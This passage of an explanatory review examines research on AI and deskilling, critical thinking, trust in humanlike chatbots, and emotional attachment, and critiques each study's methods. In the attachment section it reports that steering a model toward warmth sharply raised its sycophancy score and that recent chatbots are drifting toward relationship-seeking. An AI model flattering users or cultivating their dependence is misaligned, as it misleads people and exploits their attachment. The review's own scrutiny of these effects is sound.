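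A drop of that size could mean missed cancers, and the doctors were experienced. But they weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI, and other things may have changed at the same time. The centres were doing many more colonoscopies by then, so the doctors may have been more tired, and the patients they examined without AI may have differed from the earlier ones. Contractor and Reyes describe the pattern as consistent with deskilling, and the study's design can't support a stronger claim. The AI also marked things on a screen while the doctor watched, so the result may not apply to people who consult a chatbot.

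## What surveys and brain recordings show about critical thinking

Researchers can directly test specific skills, such as working with fractions, playing chess or performing a colonoscopy. Much of the public worry about AI concerns a broader ability, judging whether to believe a claim. Researchers call this critical thinking, but they measure at least three different things under that name.

Suppose a manager gets a sales forecast from a chatbot. A researcher could test her skill by planting a flaw in the forecast and seeing whether she finds it. The researcher could also use a questionnaire to ask whether she usually questions figures, which measures her disposition, or habit of mind, and how much thought she put into this forecast, which measures her effort on one task. These three measures can differ, since a skilled manager may barely glance at a forecast when little depends on it.

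Four recent studies are relevant to this debate, but none of them tested people's critical thinking skill. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked workers about their effort on particular tasks. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, and Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, asked people about their habits. Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025), in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, recorded brain activity while people wrote essays. Reviews tend to merge these measures. For example, Alam (2026), in *PAUSE*, cites three of the four studies together as evidence on "reasoning and critical thinking", although each measured something different.

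### Less producing and more checking

Lee and colleagues recruited 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week, asked each for three real examples of this use, and kept 936. Workers said they had thought critically in 59% of these, by which they often meant checking the output. One nurse, for instance, compared a leaflet ChatGPT wrote for newly diagnosed diabetics with her hospital's guidelines.

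For each example, workers rated on a five-point scale their confidence that the AI could do the task and that they could do it themselves. Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with half the odds of reporting critical thinking, and each extra point of self-confidence with about 30% higher odds. Once the analysis included these ratings, a worker's general trust in AI made no detectable difference.

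Workers also compared the effort of six kinds of thinking with and without AI. They reported less effort with AI in most examples, ranging from 55% for evaluating quality to 79% for understanding and summarising information. Evaluation took more effort with AI in 16% of examples, compared with 4% or 5% for each of the other five kinds. Workers tended to report less effort for five of the six kinds when they were more confident in the AI, and more effort in applying knowledge and in evaluating when they were more confident in themselves.

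Lee and colleagues describe this as a shift from doing a task to overseeing it. For example, a lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws then had to spend time checking that they existed.

The link between confidence in AI and less critical thinking may partly reflect how easy the tasks were. People trust a chatbot with simple jobs, and simple jobs need little thought. One participant who had asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional said that critical thinking "didn't feel relevant". Easy tasks don't explain the result for self-confidence as readily. People are usually more sure of themselves on easy tasks too, yet higher self-confidence was linked to more critical thinking.

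Lee and colleagues say their analysis does not establish causation. They also noticed that participants sometimes mistook less effort overall for less effort in critical thinking. Someone who has saved an hour of typing may report that the task took less thought, even if she read the result as carefully as ever.

### Two surveys of habits

Gerlich surveyed 666 people in the UK, recruited partly through social media. Almost half had a doctorate, so they were far from typical of the population. The main results are correlations, on a scale from −1 (as one thing rises, the other always falls in proportion) to 1 (the two always rise together in proportion). AI use correlated at −0.68 with critical thinking and at 0.72 with cognitive offloading, and offloading correlated at −0.75 with critical thinking.

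These would be very strong relationships for a survey. But another table in the same paper gives −0.49, 0.89 and −0.48 for the same three pairs, and Gerlich does not explain the difference. In September 2025, Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) replaced a different table, which had duplicated the one before it. The replacement still repeats the earlier table's education figures, although the two tables are supposed to describe different outcomes. These problems make the exact numbers hard to rely on.

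The measures are a bigger problem. Gerlich says the study used the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people evaluate arguments and design experiments, but the published questionnaire contains no such tasks. In all eight of its critical-thinking questions, people rate themselves, for example on how well they can tell fake news from real news. Four of the eight mention AI, such as one about questioning the assumptions behind information from AI tools, so someone who never uses AI has little basis for answering them. The offloading questions cover search engines, smartphones and other digital devices, and one is only about whether technology has made information faster to find.

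In spring 2025, Choudhuri and colleagues used better-tested questionnaires to survey 299 STEM students at five North American universities. They measured three habits: reflection (noticing gaps in one's own understanding), need for understanding (wanting to know why a method works) and critical thinking (openness to other views combined with scepticism about evidence).

Students who used AI more routinely reported less reflection, critical thinking and need for understanding. In the statistical model, a student one standard deviation higher in AI use scored 0.66, 0.41 and 0.21 standard deviations lower on these measures, respectively. The paper gives a positive confidence interval for need for understanding, 0.09 to 0.34, even though the estimate is negative, which must be an error. Students who trusted AI more also used it more.

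According to Choudhuri and colleagues, the most affected students were those who enjoyed technology, tolerated risk and felt confident with computers. The pattern was the same among more senior students and those with more AI experience, so neither trait seemed to protect them.

In the model, students who enjoy technology scored lower because they used AI more. The researchers did not test whether the same amount of use affects these students differently, so the result does not show that it is worse for them. The result for confidence also need not contradict Lee and colleagues, who found that self-confidence went with more critical thinking. They asked about confidence in doing the task, while the student survey asked about confidence with computers, which a student can have while still being unsure of her chemistry.

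### Which way the arrows point

Gerlich used mediation analysis, which splits the association between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that does not. The total effect of AI use on critical thinking was −0.42, of which −0.25 ran through offloading. Gerlich concludes that AI use leads people to offload, which in turn weakens their critical thinking. But at least three causal stories could produce the same survey answers:

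- AI use → more offloading → less critical thinking
- less critical thinking → more offloading → more AI use
- age, education or attitude → all three

Mediation analysis can't choose between the first two, because the researcher decides the order before doing the calculation. Gerlich's first set of correlations can illustrate this. When all three measures are on the same standardised scale, the indirect effect is the first step multiplied by the second. For the first story, the first step is the correlation between AI use and offloading, 0.72. The second is the link between offloading and critical thinking among people with the same AI use:

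(−0.75 − 0.72 × −0.68) / (1 − 0.72²) = −0.54

indirect effect = 0.72 × −0.54 = −0.39

That is 57% of the total association of −0.68. For the second story, the first step is the correlation between critical thinking and offloading, −0.75. The second is the link between offloading and AI use among people with the same critical-thinking score:

(0.72 − −0.75 × −0.68) / (1 − 0.75²) = 0.48

indirect effect = −0.75 × 0.48 = −0.36

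That is 53% of the total, so offloading appears to "mediate" more than half of the association in either direction. Both explanations reproduce the three correlations exactly. A larger survey would make the percentages more precise but could not show which explanation is true.

The second explanation is quite plausible. In the survey by Lee and colleagues, people who generally reflected more on their work were more likely to report thinking critically when they used AI, which suggests that people bring some of these habits to their use of AI. Choudhuri and colleagues propose a "cognitive debt cycle", in which relying on AI weakens students' abilities and weaker abilities make them rely on it more. If they are right, the effect runs in both directions, and a survey taken once can't show how strong it is in each.

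Age could also explain part of the pattern. Gerlich's younger participants used AI more and rated their critical thinking lower, and the main regression table does not list age as a predictor. Education seems to matter less. In the set of correlations that includes it, education correlates at −0.34 with AI use and 0.34 with critical thinking. Holding education constant weakens the correlation between AI use and critical thinking only from −0.49 to −0.42.

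Self-ratings can also bias the results. People who take pride in thinking independently may understate how often they use AI and overstate how often they check their sources. Enough such people would create a negative correlation between reported AI use and reported critical thinking, even if AI had no effect on anyone's thinking. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, since careful thinkers may notice their own lapses and rate themselves lower.

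None of this rules out harm. Randomised trials have shown that practice with ready-made answers can reduce learning, but those trials measured learning in particular subjects, not the general habit of questioning claims.

### Essays written under an EEG

The study by Kosmyna and colleagues went beyond self-reports. It assigned 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tool, 18 in each group. PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing* reports that they were aged 18 to 39 and came from five universities in the Boston area. Everyone wrote in three sessions. Eighteen returned for a fourth, in which former ChatGPT users wrote unaided and people who had written unaided used ChatGPT. The study took four months.

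Participants wore electroencephalogram (EEG) sensors, which record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, or how strongly the signal at one sensor seems to influence the signal at another. Connectivity was strongest in the group without tools, weaker with a search engine and weakest with ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also felt less ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them minutes after finishing.

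By the third session, the ChatGPT group was mostly copying and pasting, so it is not surprising that they struggled to quote sentences they had not written. Their weaker sense of ownership may also have accurately reflected who had done the work. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, add that quoting one sentence is a poor measure of learning and that understanding the argument matters more. They also note that search-engine users could quote their essays about as well as people who had no tools. If outside help in general caused the problem, search users should have shown some of it.

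### Why lower connectivity is not damage

An EEG recorded during a task shows what the brain is doing at the time. Pasting text and composing it are different tasks, so a difference in brain activity between them is not evidence of injury or lost ability, just as a slower heartbeat on a bus than on a bicycle is not a sign of heart disease. People who always paste text may become less able to compose it, but to find out, researchers would have to give them and people who compose their own text the same writing task.

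Lower connectivity can be interpreted in several ways. When it fell between the second and third sessions in the ChatGPT and search groups, Kosmyna and colleagues suggested that people's brains had become more efficient in a familiar setting. But they interpreted low connectivity among former ChatGPT users in the final session as a sign of under-engagement. Stanković and colleagues note that lower connectivity could also reflect a change of strategy, a shift of attention or low motivation.

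In the fourth session, former ChatGPT users had to write unaided. Their brain connectivity was higher than that of the group without tools in its first session, but lower than the peaks that group reached in its second and third. The gap from those peaks may reflect practice at writing unaided in the laboratory, because this was the former ChatGPT users' first unaided essay in the study, while the other group had written three. Teachers and an AI judge both gave the former ChatGPT users' essays high scores.

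Everyone in the fourth session also chose from topics they had already written about, which could have affected their memory and brain activity. No group used the same tool again on a familiar topic, so the study cannot separate the effect of switching tools from the effect of repeating a topic. Stanković and colleagues found that the paper's accounts of recall in this session conflict, with one part reporting better quoting by the former ChatGPT users and the discussion reporting the opposite.

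They also criticize the statistics. They calculate that the study needed about 159 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but it had 54. Researchers usually accept an 80% chance, and 54 is few even by that standard. The study's researchers ran up to 1,000 comparisons between pairs of sensors and did not explain clearly how they had corrected for chance findings. The paper calls a connection "significant" if it was stronger in one group than in another, so counting these connections does not measure overall brain activity. In the beta frequency range, the ChatGPT group had more of them than the group without tools.

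Kosmyna and a co-author objected to some of the news coverage, and in their *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"* (2025) they asked people not to describe the results with words such as "brain rot", "harm" or "damage". But "Your Brain on ChatGPT" itself warns of "a likely decrease in learning skills", which is a stronger claim than a final session with 18 people can support.

The paper's subtitle also helped to popularise the term "cognitive debt". It comes from "technical debt", programmers' term for hasty code that saves time now and causes trouble later. As *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) explains, some researchers use "cognitive debt" for a decline in one person's engagement and skills, while others use it for a team that no longer understands its own software. Both uses assume that harm comes later, but none of these four studies measured later harm to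 individuals' critical thinking.

To measure how AI use affects critical thinking over time, researchers would have to give the same people a real test of critical thinking at least twice, months or years apart, and record how they used AI in between. Standard tests include the Watson-Glaser and the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Lee and colleagues, Gerlich, and Choudhuri and colleagues all call for research that follows people over time, but none of them did it.

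Alam describes a study by Rismanchian and colleagues, who analysed 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, study time fell sharply on the kinds of problem that students could easily hand to an AI, and performance on later supervised questions suffered. Those questions tested how much students had retained, not how well they could judge whether an argument is sound.

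## How humanlike features affect trust

People who trust a chatbot tend to check its answers less, and a common worry is that companies gain too much of this trust by making chatbots seem human. On this view, a feature such as a friendly voice makes a chatbot seem more like a person, so people trust it more and then rely on it more, perhaps by following its advice without looking anywhere else.

Many features could start this process. A chatbot can call itself "I", speak aloud, have a name and a face, say that it feels sorry for the user, or keep a conversation flowing. It can also display "thinking", text about how it is approaching a question, before it answers. But the process can stop at any step. A user may barely notice that the chatbot is named David, may find it humanlike without trusting it, or may trust it and still check a medicine's dose elsewhere.

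### Competence and goodwill

People can trust an adviser's competence, goodwill, or both. A kind uncle who knows nothing about pensions, for example, has goodwill but not competence. Psychologists call trust in competence "cognitive" or "performance" trust, and trust in goodwill "affective" or "moral" trust, although the definitions vary a little. Everett and colleagues point out that an AI system can also deserve one kind of trust without the other, since it can be capable but deceptive.

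Features that make a chatbot seem more human do not always make people trust it more. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 58 people talked to versions of Google's Gemini with different levels of warmth and competence. Raising competence from the lowest level to the highest added 2.3 points to trust on a seven-point scale, while raising warmth added only 0.6. Warmth added 1.3 points to how human the chatbot seemed, and competence made no clear difference. In a parallel experiment with 57 people, a chatbot that claimed to share the user's feelings seemed more human but was not trusted more, while one that showed it understood those feelings both seemed more human and was trusted more. The participants were 21 years old on average, and each tried every combination, which probably made the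 contrasts more obvious than in ordinary use.

Whether extra trust is a problem depends on how reliable the system is. Suppose a chatbot is right on 95% of cooking questions and 60% of medicine questions, and a user expects it to be right 80% of the time on both. She trusts it too little about cooking and too much about medicines. If a pleasant voice raises her expectation to 85%, her estimate moves closer to the chatbot's actual accuracy on cooking but further from it on medicines.

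### A voice and the word "I"

Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, tested how a voice and the word "I" affected 2,165 Americans' perceptions of a system and its answers. Participants saw the answers as text, with or without a voice reading them aloud, introduced by either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The voice made the system seem more human and its answers more accurate. The word "I" raised perceived accuracy and lowered perceived risk in only one context. Participants may have stopped noticing the introduction because they saw it with all 20 answers.

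*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the results for 1,485 of these people. The voice had similar effects in every generation. Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, found the system the least human and trusted it the least. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, gave the system above-average ratings for humanness but below-average ratings for the accuracy of its answers, which does not fit the idea that people simply trust a system more when it seems more human.

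As far as the researchers knew, all the answers were accurate, so Generation Z's scepticism was misplaced on these questions and the voice moved people's ratings closer to the truth. The voice might also have made wrong answers more believable, but the experiment included none. The experiment also can't separate the effects of age and generation, so it is unclear whether today's 20-year-olds will become more trusting by the time they are 60.

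### Investment advice from "David"

In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people, more than 90% of them in the US, ask a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a photo of a man or a picture of a computer, the name "David" or a code, and a chatty or a procedural style. Participants then rated how human it seemed, how much they trusted it, and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

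A chatty style did the most to make the chatbot seem human, raising its score by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo added 0.20 points, and the name had practically no effect.

None of the chatbot designs detectably changed either kind of trust. Trust was higher among people who found the chatbot more human, whichever version they had seen, but this is a correlation, and people who already trust an adviser may see it as more human. The results therefore fall well short of supporting the claim in the paper's abstract that anthropomorphism reduces perceived risk by increasing both kinds of trust.

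The figures for risk also point in two directions. People who found the chatbot more human trusted its competence more, and people who trusted its competence saw less risk in its advice. But at a given level of trust in its competence, people who found it more human saw *more* risk. For each extra point of perceived humanness, the risk rating changed by:

through trust in competence: 0.218 × −0.320 = −0.070

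by all other routes: +0.154

in total: −0.070 + 0.154 = +0.084

Overall, people who found the chatbot more human thought its advice slightly riskier. Trust in the chatbot's goodwill was weakly linked to higher perceived risk in some analyses, and in others the link was indistinguishable from zero.

Perceived humanness was linked to lower perceived risk through greater trust in competence, but this indirect link was about a third weaker among people who said they knew a lot about finance than among those who said they knew little. In the more knowledgeable group, perceived humanness also had a clearer direct link to higher perceived risk. Reani and colleagues suggest that these people may hear a warm tone as a sales tactic. Participants rated their own knowledge, though, so the difference may partly reflect confidence.

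The study found no direct effect of design on trust, but it could easily have missed a small one, so the result does not prove that design is harmless. The most humanlike version scored 0.57 points higher on humanness than the most machine-like one. If the correlations reflect a causal effect of humanness on trust, that difference would raise trust in competence by 0.57 × 0.218 = 0.12 points, or about 0.14 standard deviations. A study with roughly 157 people per version would usually fail to detect an effect that small.

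### Four-minute chats in ten countries

Most research has used Western participants, and much of it has asked them about imaginary systems. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues ran two experiments at Google in which 3,500 people held live, open-ended conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o in their own languages. Participants knew the chatbot was a machine, and it had instructions not to claim otherwise.

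In the first experiment, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. 68% then rated the chatbot as humanlike and 75% rated it as conscious. When people described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%), the speed of its replies (23%) and whether it seemed authentic (18%). The percentages from these descriptions are rough because a language model sorted the answers, and two researchers who labelled a sample often disagreed with each other (average kappa 0.28).

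How much consciousness people attribute to AI probably depends a great deal on the question they are asked. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 Americans rated ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100, and the median rating was 6.

People in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria rated the chatbot 3.98 out of 5 on average for being humanlike. The average was 3.29 in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the US. Some of this gap may come from differences in how people use rating scales, one of the problems with cross-cultural surveys that Everett and colleagues list. About three-quarters of all participants said they would prefer an even more humanlike AI.

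The second experiment, with 400 people in each of six countries, varied two aspects of the design, presentation and sociability. The humanlike version had a local first name and a human emoji, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies, while the machine-like version had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral tone. The sociable version was warm, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the less sociable version kept to the facts.

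The chatbot version with both humanlike presentation and sociability was rated 0.39 points more humanlike on a five-point scale than the version with neither. Presentation alone added 0.20 and sociability alone 0.18, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. Neither made the chatbot seem more competent or intelligent. The fully humanlike version clearly raised anthropomorphism only in Brazil, Germany and the US. The differences in Egypt, India and Japan could be due to chance, although the paper's abstract says that the design raised anthropomorphism in all the countries sampled.

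The researchers measured trust by behaviour, using an investment game. Each participant received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The points sent tripled, and the chatbot decided how many to give back. People sent almost the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (*d* = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out an effect as big as 0.2. Their stated trust did not rise significantly either. They did send more messages to the most humanlike version (*d* = 0.25), but a chatbot that keeps asking friendly questions will get more replies.

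In the game, the researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, so anyone who took this literally should have sent it nothing. Everett and colleagues also doubt that such games carry over well to AI, which is unlikely to value money as people do. At best, the game tests whether people expect a chatbot to be generous, and someone who doesn't could still believe what it says about a drug such as ibuprofen.

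### Brazil and Japan

The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design made people more inclined to use the chatbot again, see it as a friend and say they trusted it. In Japan, the version with humanlike presentation but no extra sociability had the opposite effect on all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are more familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice inauthenticity.

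The version that put Japanese participants off combined emojis and slang with a matter-of-fact manner. A simpler possible explanation is that people dislike that mixture whether or not it seems human.

The results for individual countries are also uncertain. Each version had only about 100 users per country. The researchers compared three humanlike versions with the machine-like one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. If design had no effect anywhere, about five would still pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory, yet they conclude from it that rules on humanlike AI should take account of culture. That may be sensible, but supporting that conclusion would require a larger study that predicted the Brazilian and Japanese results in advance.

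### Visible "thinking"

The clearest effects on trust come from a feature that is only partly humanlike, a statement a chatbot shows before it gives advice. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people tell a chatbot about a bad habit and a troubling feeling. Before the advice, one group saw a statement that the chatbot aimed to be supportive, another saw a statement that it would rely on expert knowledge, and a third saw no statement. The chatbot followed the same instructions when advising all three groups.

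The supportive statement made the chatbot seem warmer than no statement did. The statement promising expertise raised the chatbot's score for "understanding and trust" from 62 to 72 out of 100, even though the way it produced its advice hadn't changed. Only one of the four questions behind that score is about trust, and the other three are about whether the chatbot understood the user.

Showing an AI's reasoning can also change people's decisions. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants sometimes had relevant information that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77% of these cases when they saw only its answer, and in about 82% when they also saw its reasoning. A short version of the reasoning raised agreement as much as a long one.

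*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures misplaced trust more directly, as the share of answers people judged correct that were in fact wrong:

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

This share was 42% among people who saw the model's reasoning and lowest among people who saw the case for and against the answer. The share depends on how many wrong answers the researchers included, so the figures are useful only for comparing ways of presenting an answer. These effects also may not depend on the model seeming human, since a plausible argument in a textbook can persuade people too.

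### Whether humanlike design breeds over-trust

The claim that humanlike design generally makes people trust too much is wrong, or at least undemonstrated. A voice raised perceived accuracy, but a name had no effect in the investment study, and a package of humanlike features did not change behaviour in the trust game. Humanlike descriptions also seem to have little effect. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024), 954 people chose between imaginary products, and humanlike wording ("knows", "decides") did not make them more likely to trust a product overall.

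These results don't show that humanlike design is harmless either. The ten-country chats were about subjects like food, where little was at stake. More importantly, every version in those experiments was a fluent chatbot, and the flow of the conversation was the feature users mentioned most often. Because the experiments compared a very humanlike system with a slightly less humanlike one, we can't tell from them how much fluent conversation alone increases trust.

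Most of the evidence also consists of ratings. Reani, Kadambi, Cohn and Cox and their colleagues all asked people how much they trusted a system or how accurate it seemed. The trust game and the rates of agreement with an AI measure what people did. The two kinds of measure gave different results in the study by Colombatto and colleagues, in which participants answered questions about countries' populations and could change their answers after seeing advice supposedly from ChatGPT. Participants who thought ChatGPT was more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took its advice slightly less often (−0.10). Those who thought it was more intelligent took its advice more often.

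The most relevant test would vary how human a system seems and count how many wrong answers people accept. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close, though it varied what people heard about chatbots rather than the chatbots themselves. People who watched a short video presenting chatbots as companions attributed more mental capacities to them. In a follow-up with 604 people, those who watched a video presenting chatbots as machines relied less on logically inconsistent answers.

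### What a short chat can miss

Participants in these experiments usually used an unfamiliar chatbot for a few minutes, and many had already used others for months. A four-minute conversation with a cheerful chatbot called "Alex" may do little to change an opinion formed over hundreds of earlier ones. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their trust ratings may partly reflect this earlier experience.

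Trust between people grows through shared history, so a chatbot that remembers a daughter's exam and asks how it went may gain a kind of trust that a name and a photo can't produce in a single session. Familiarity could also reduce trust, because regular users see more mistakes. Everett and colleagues report that trust in an algorithm falls quickly once people see it make mistakes, especially on easy tasks. Experiments on attachment last several weeks and can track some of these changes, but the ten-country study recorded only people's immediate reactions.

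## Emotional attachment to AI over weeks of use

A short chat can show whether people enjoy a chatbot's company, but not whether they would miss it. According to attachment theory, developed to describe close human bonds, people try to stay near those they are attached to and become distressed when they lose them. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that users of AI companions show these signs too, and that the companions draw users into looking after them. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) had a companion that constantly asked her to reassure it of her love.

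Attachment to a friend or partner is usually good for people. To judge whether attachment to a chatbot is harmful, researchers have to look at what people gain from it as well as how strong it is.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the pull to seek it out or continue it. The two normally go together, but a person can want something without liking it. A man might open a phone game every night, months after it stopped being fun. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge developed this idea to explain addiction, in which people can crave a drug more and more without enjoying it more.

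When people still want something they have stopped liking, that is a warning sign because the desire no longer depends on what they gain. In severe cases, such as gambling, people carry on despite serious harm. More often they lose time they could have spent sleeping, exercising or seeing friends.

Deepening attachment to an AI as the excitement fades is only a warning sign. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that the same thing happens in a good marriage. They therefore also measured whether people felt understood and whether their mental health improved.

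### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, needed a chatbot whose warmth they could adjust precisely. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer. The researchers trained an extra list, called a steering vector, on about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair tried to build a relationship with the user, and the other avoided doing so. They then added a multiple of this vector, λ, at one layer of the model Llama-3.1-70B:

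steered numbers = original numbers + λ × steering vector

They used five settings. At λ = 1 the chatbot joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have life experiences and took a personal interest in the user. At λ = −1 it was cold and formal, and at 0 it behaved as usual. Users can often get a chatbot to drop a written instruction about its style, for example by asking it to act more like a tool. The steered model hardly changed when tested with simulated requests of this kind.

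Increasing the vector's setting from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range, also raised the model's sycophancy score from 37% to 89%. The trial therefore can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of being agreed with.

The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and race. They talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a setting, a topic (personal wellbeing or UK policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later. The researchers recruited both samples from the same pool but did not randomly assign people between them, so differences between the samples are weaker evidence than differences within them.

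### Four weeks with a warm or a cool chatbot

The table compares people given the two warm settings (0.5 and 1) with people given the two cool ones (−0.5 and −1). All the measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Warm minus cool | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Gap fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 | No clear change |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warmer settings |
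| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warmer settings |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared only before and after |

The warm chatbots lost much of their early advantage, partly because people grew bored with them and partly because people came to like the cool ones more. Ratings of how engaging the warm chatbots were fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the cool chatbots rose by 0.19, so the rise accounts for slightly more than half of the narrowing.

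Sadness about the end of conversations, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. They were all also about to lose a small regular payment, which could have added to the sadness in every group but would not explain why warmth made a difference.

Liking and wanting diverged in this trial, but the evidence on wanting is weaker than that on liking. It relies heavily on one question about sadness, and the faster rise in wanting with warmer settings was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.045).

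To measure behaviour as well, the researchers told participants at the end that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned nothing, yet 44% did it. The share did not differ clearly between the warm and cool chatbots overall, partly because many people said goodbye to even the coldest version.

The paper reports an odds ratio of 2.02 for saying goodbye after a month compared with after a single session. This implies that about 44% of people said goodbye after a month and about 28% after a single session, which is less than the doubling in likelihood the paper describes. Some of the difference may be politeness towards a more familiar conversation partner.

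### Who wanted more and liked less

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by whether each person's liking and wanting had risen or fallen. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which they call a signal of "dependency formation". That label is too strong, because the sorting used only the direction of each change. Someone whose sadness rose from 20 to 22 while their enjoyment fell from 71 to 70 would be included in the 23%.

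Wanting rose while liking fell in fewer people than would be expected if the two were unrelated. Wanting rose for 68% of all participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both by chance. For most people, wanting and liking moved in the same direction.

The randomised comparison between chatbots is more informative. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cool one, about one more showed the pattern. When people who had personal conversations with a warm chatbot were compared with people who had political conversations with a cool one, the difference was one more for every 11.

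### More warmth is not always more appealing

Engagement, attachment, seeing the chatbot as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at moderate warmth (λ = 0.5), and people liked the warmest version less. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel at robots that look almost human. With addictive drugs, by contrast, a larger dose tends to produce more dependence.

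In the same study, GPT-4.1 scored replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year, and the median 2025 model matched a setting of about 0.28. Commercial chatbots were therefore moving towards the setting that produced the most attachment.

Companies often train models on people's ratings of brief exchanges, and warmth appeals most in a first conversation. This could explain the trend, although the study did not test it. If so, the trend might level off near the level of warmth people rated highest, because they rated the warmest version lower.

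### Personal topics and memory

Talking about personal matters had a similar effect to using a warm chatbot. In the first session, people who discussed personal matters found the chatbot 2.6 points more engaging than people who discussed politics did. Averaged over the month, they did not find it clearly more engaging, and they rated it 4.3 points less helpful. But their reliance on it was 7 points higher in the first week and 10 points higher in the fourth. Reliance here meant wishing they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions, or acting on what it had told them.

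Memory had much less effect than warmth. People noticed it, rating how well the chatbot remembered them at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for chatbots without memory. But it had no detectable effect on how engaging or likeable they found the chatbot, or on their mental health. Memory made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend than a tool (3 points, compared with 14 for warmth). Warm chatbots seemed more personalised even without memory. A question such as "How are you feeling about it all?" may make people feel known, although a chatbot can ask it without knowing anything about them.

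### No lasting benefit to mental health

People felt a little better after talking to a warm chatbot than after a cool one (2.5 points on a 100-point scale), but the difference shrank over the month. Kirk and colleagues also gave standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social ties before and after the trial. Warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04, −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but very small effects over four weeks.

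People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. This does not mean that the personal conversations hurt them. Their emotional health was about the same as that of people who had only one session, while the political group's was better by 0.09. (The paper gives a confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.25 for this figure, which is so lopsided that at least one of the numbers is probably wrong.)

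Kirk and colleagues suggest that personal conversations may have taken up time that people could have spent on something better for them. The political result is also hard to reconcile with the abstract's statement that four weeks of AI use brought no discernible benefit. But the comparison with the single-session sample was not randomised, so both interpretations are uncertain. The researchers note that their chatbot resembled a general-purpose assistant, not one trained to give therapy.

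### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial on chatbots and loneliness comes from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and analysed data from 981 of them. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss set personal topics, set impersonal topics or anything they liked. The four outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

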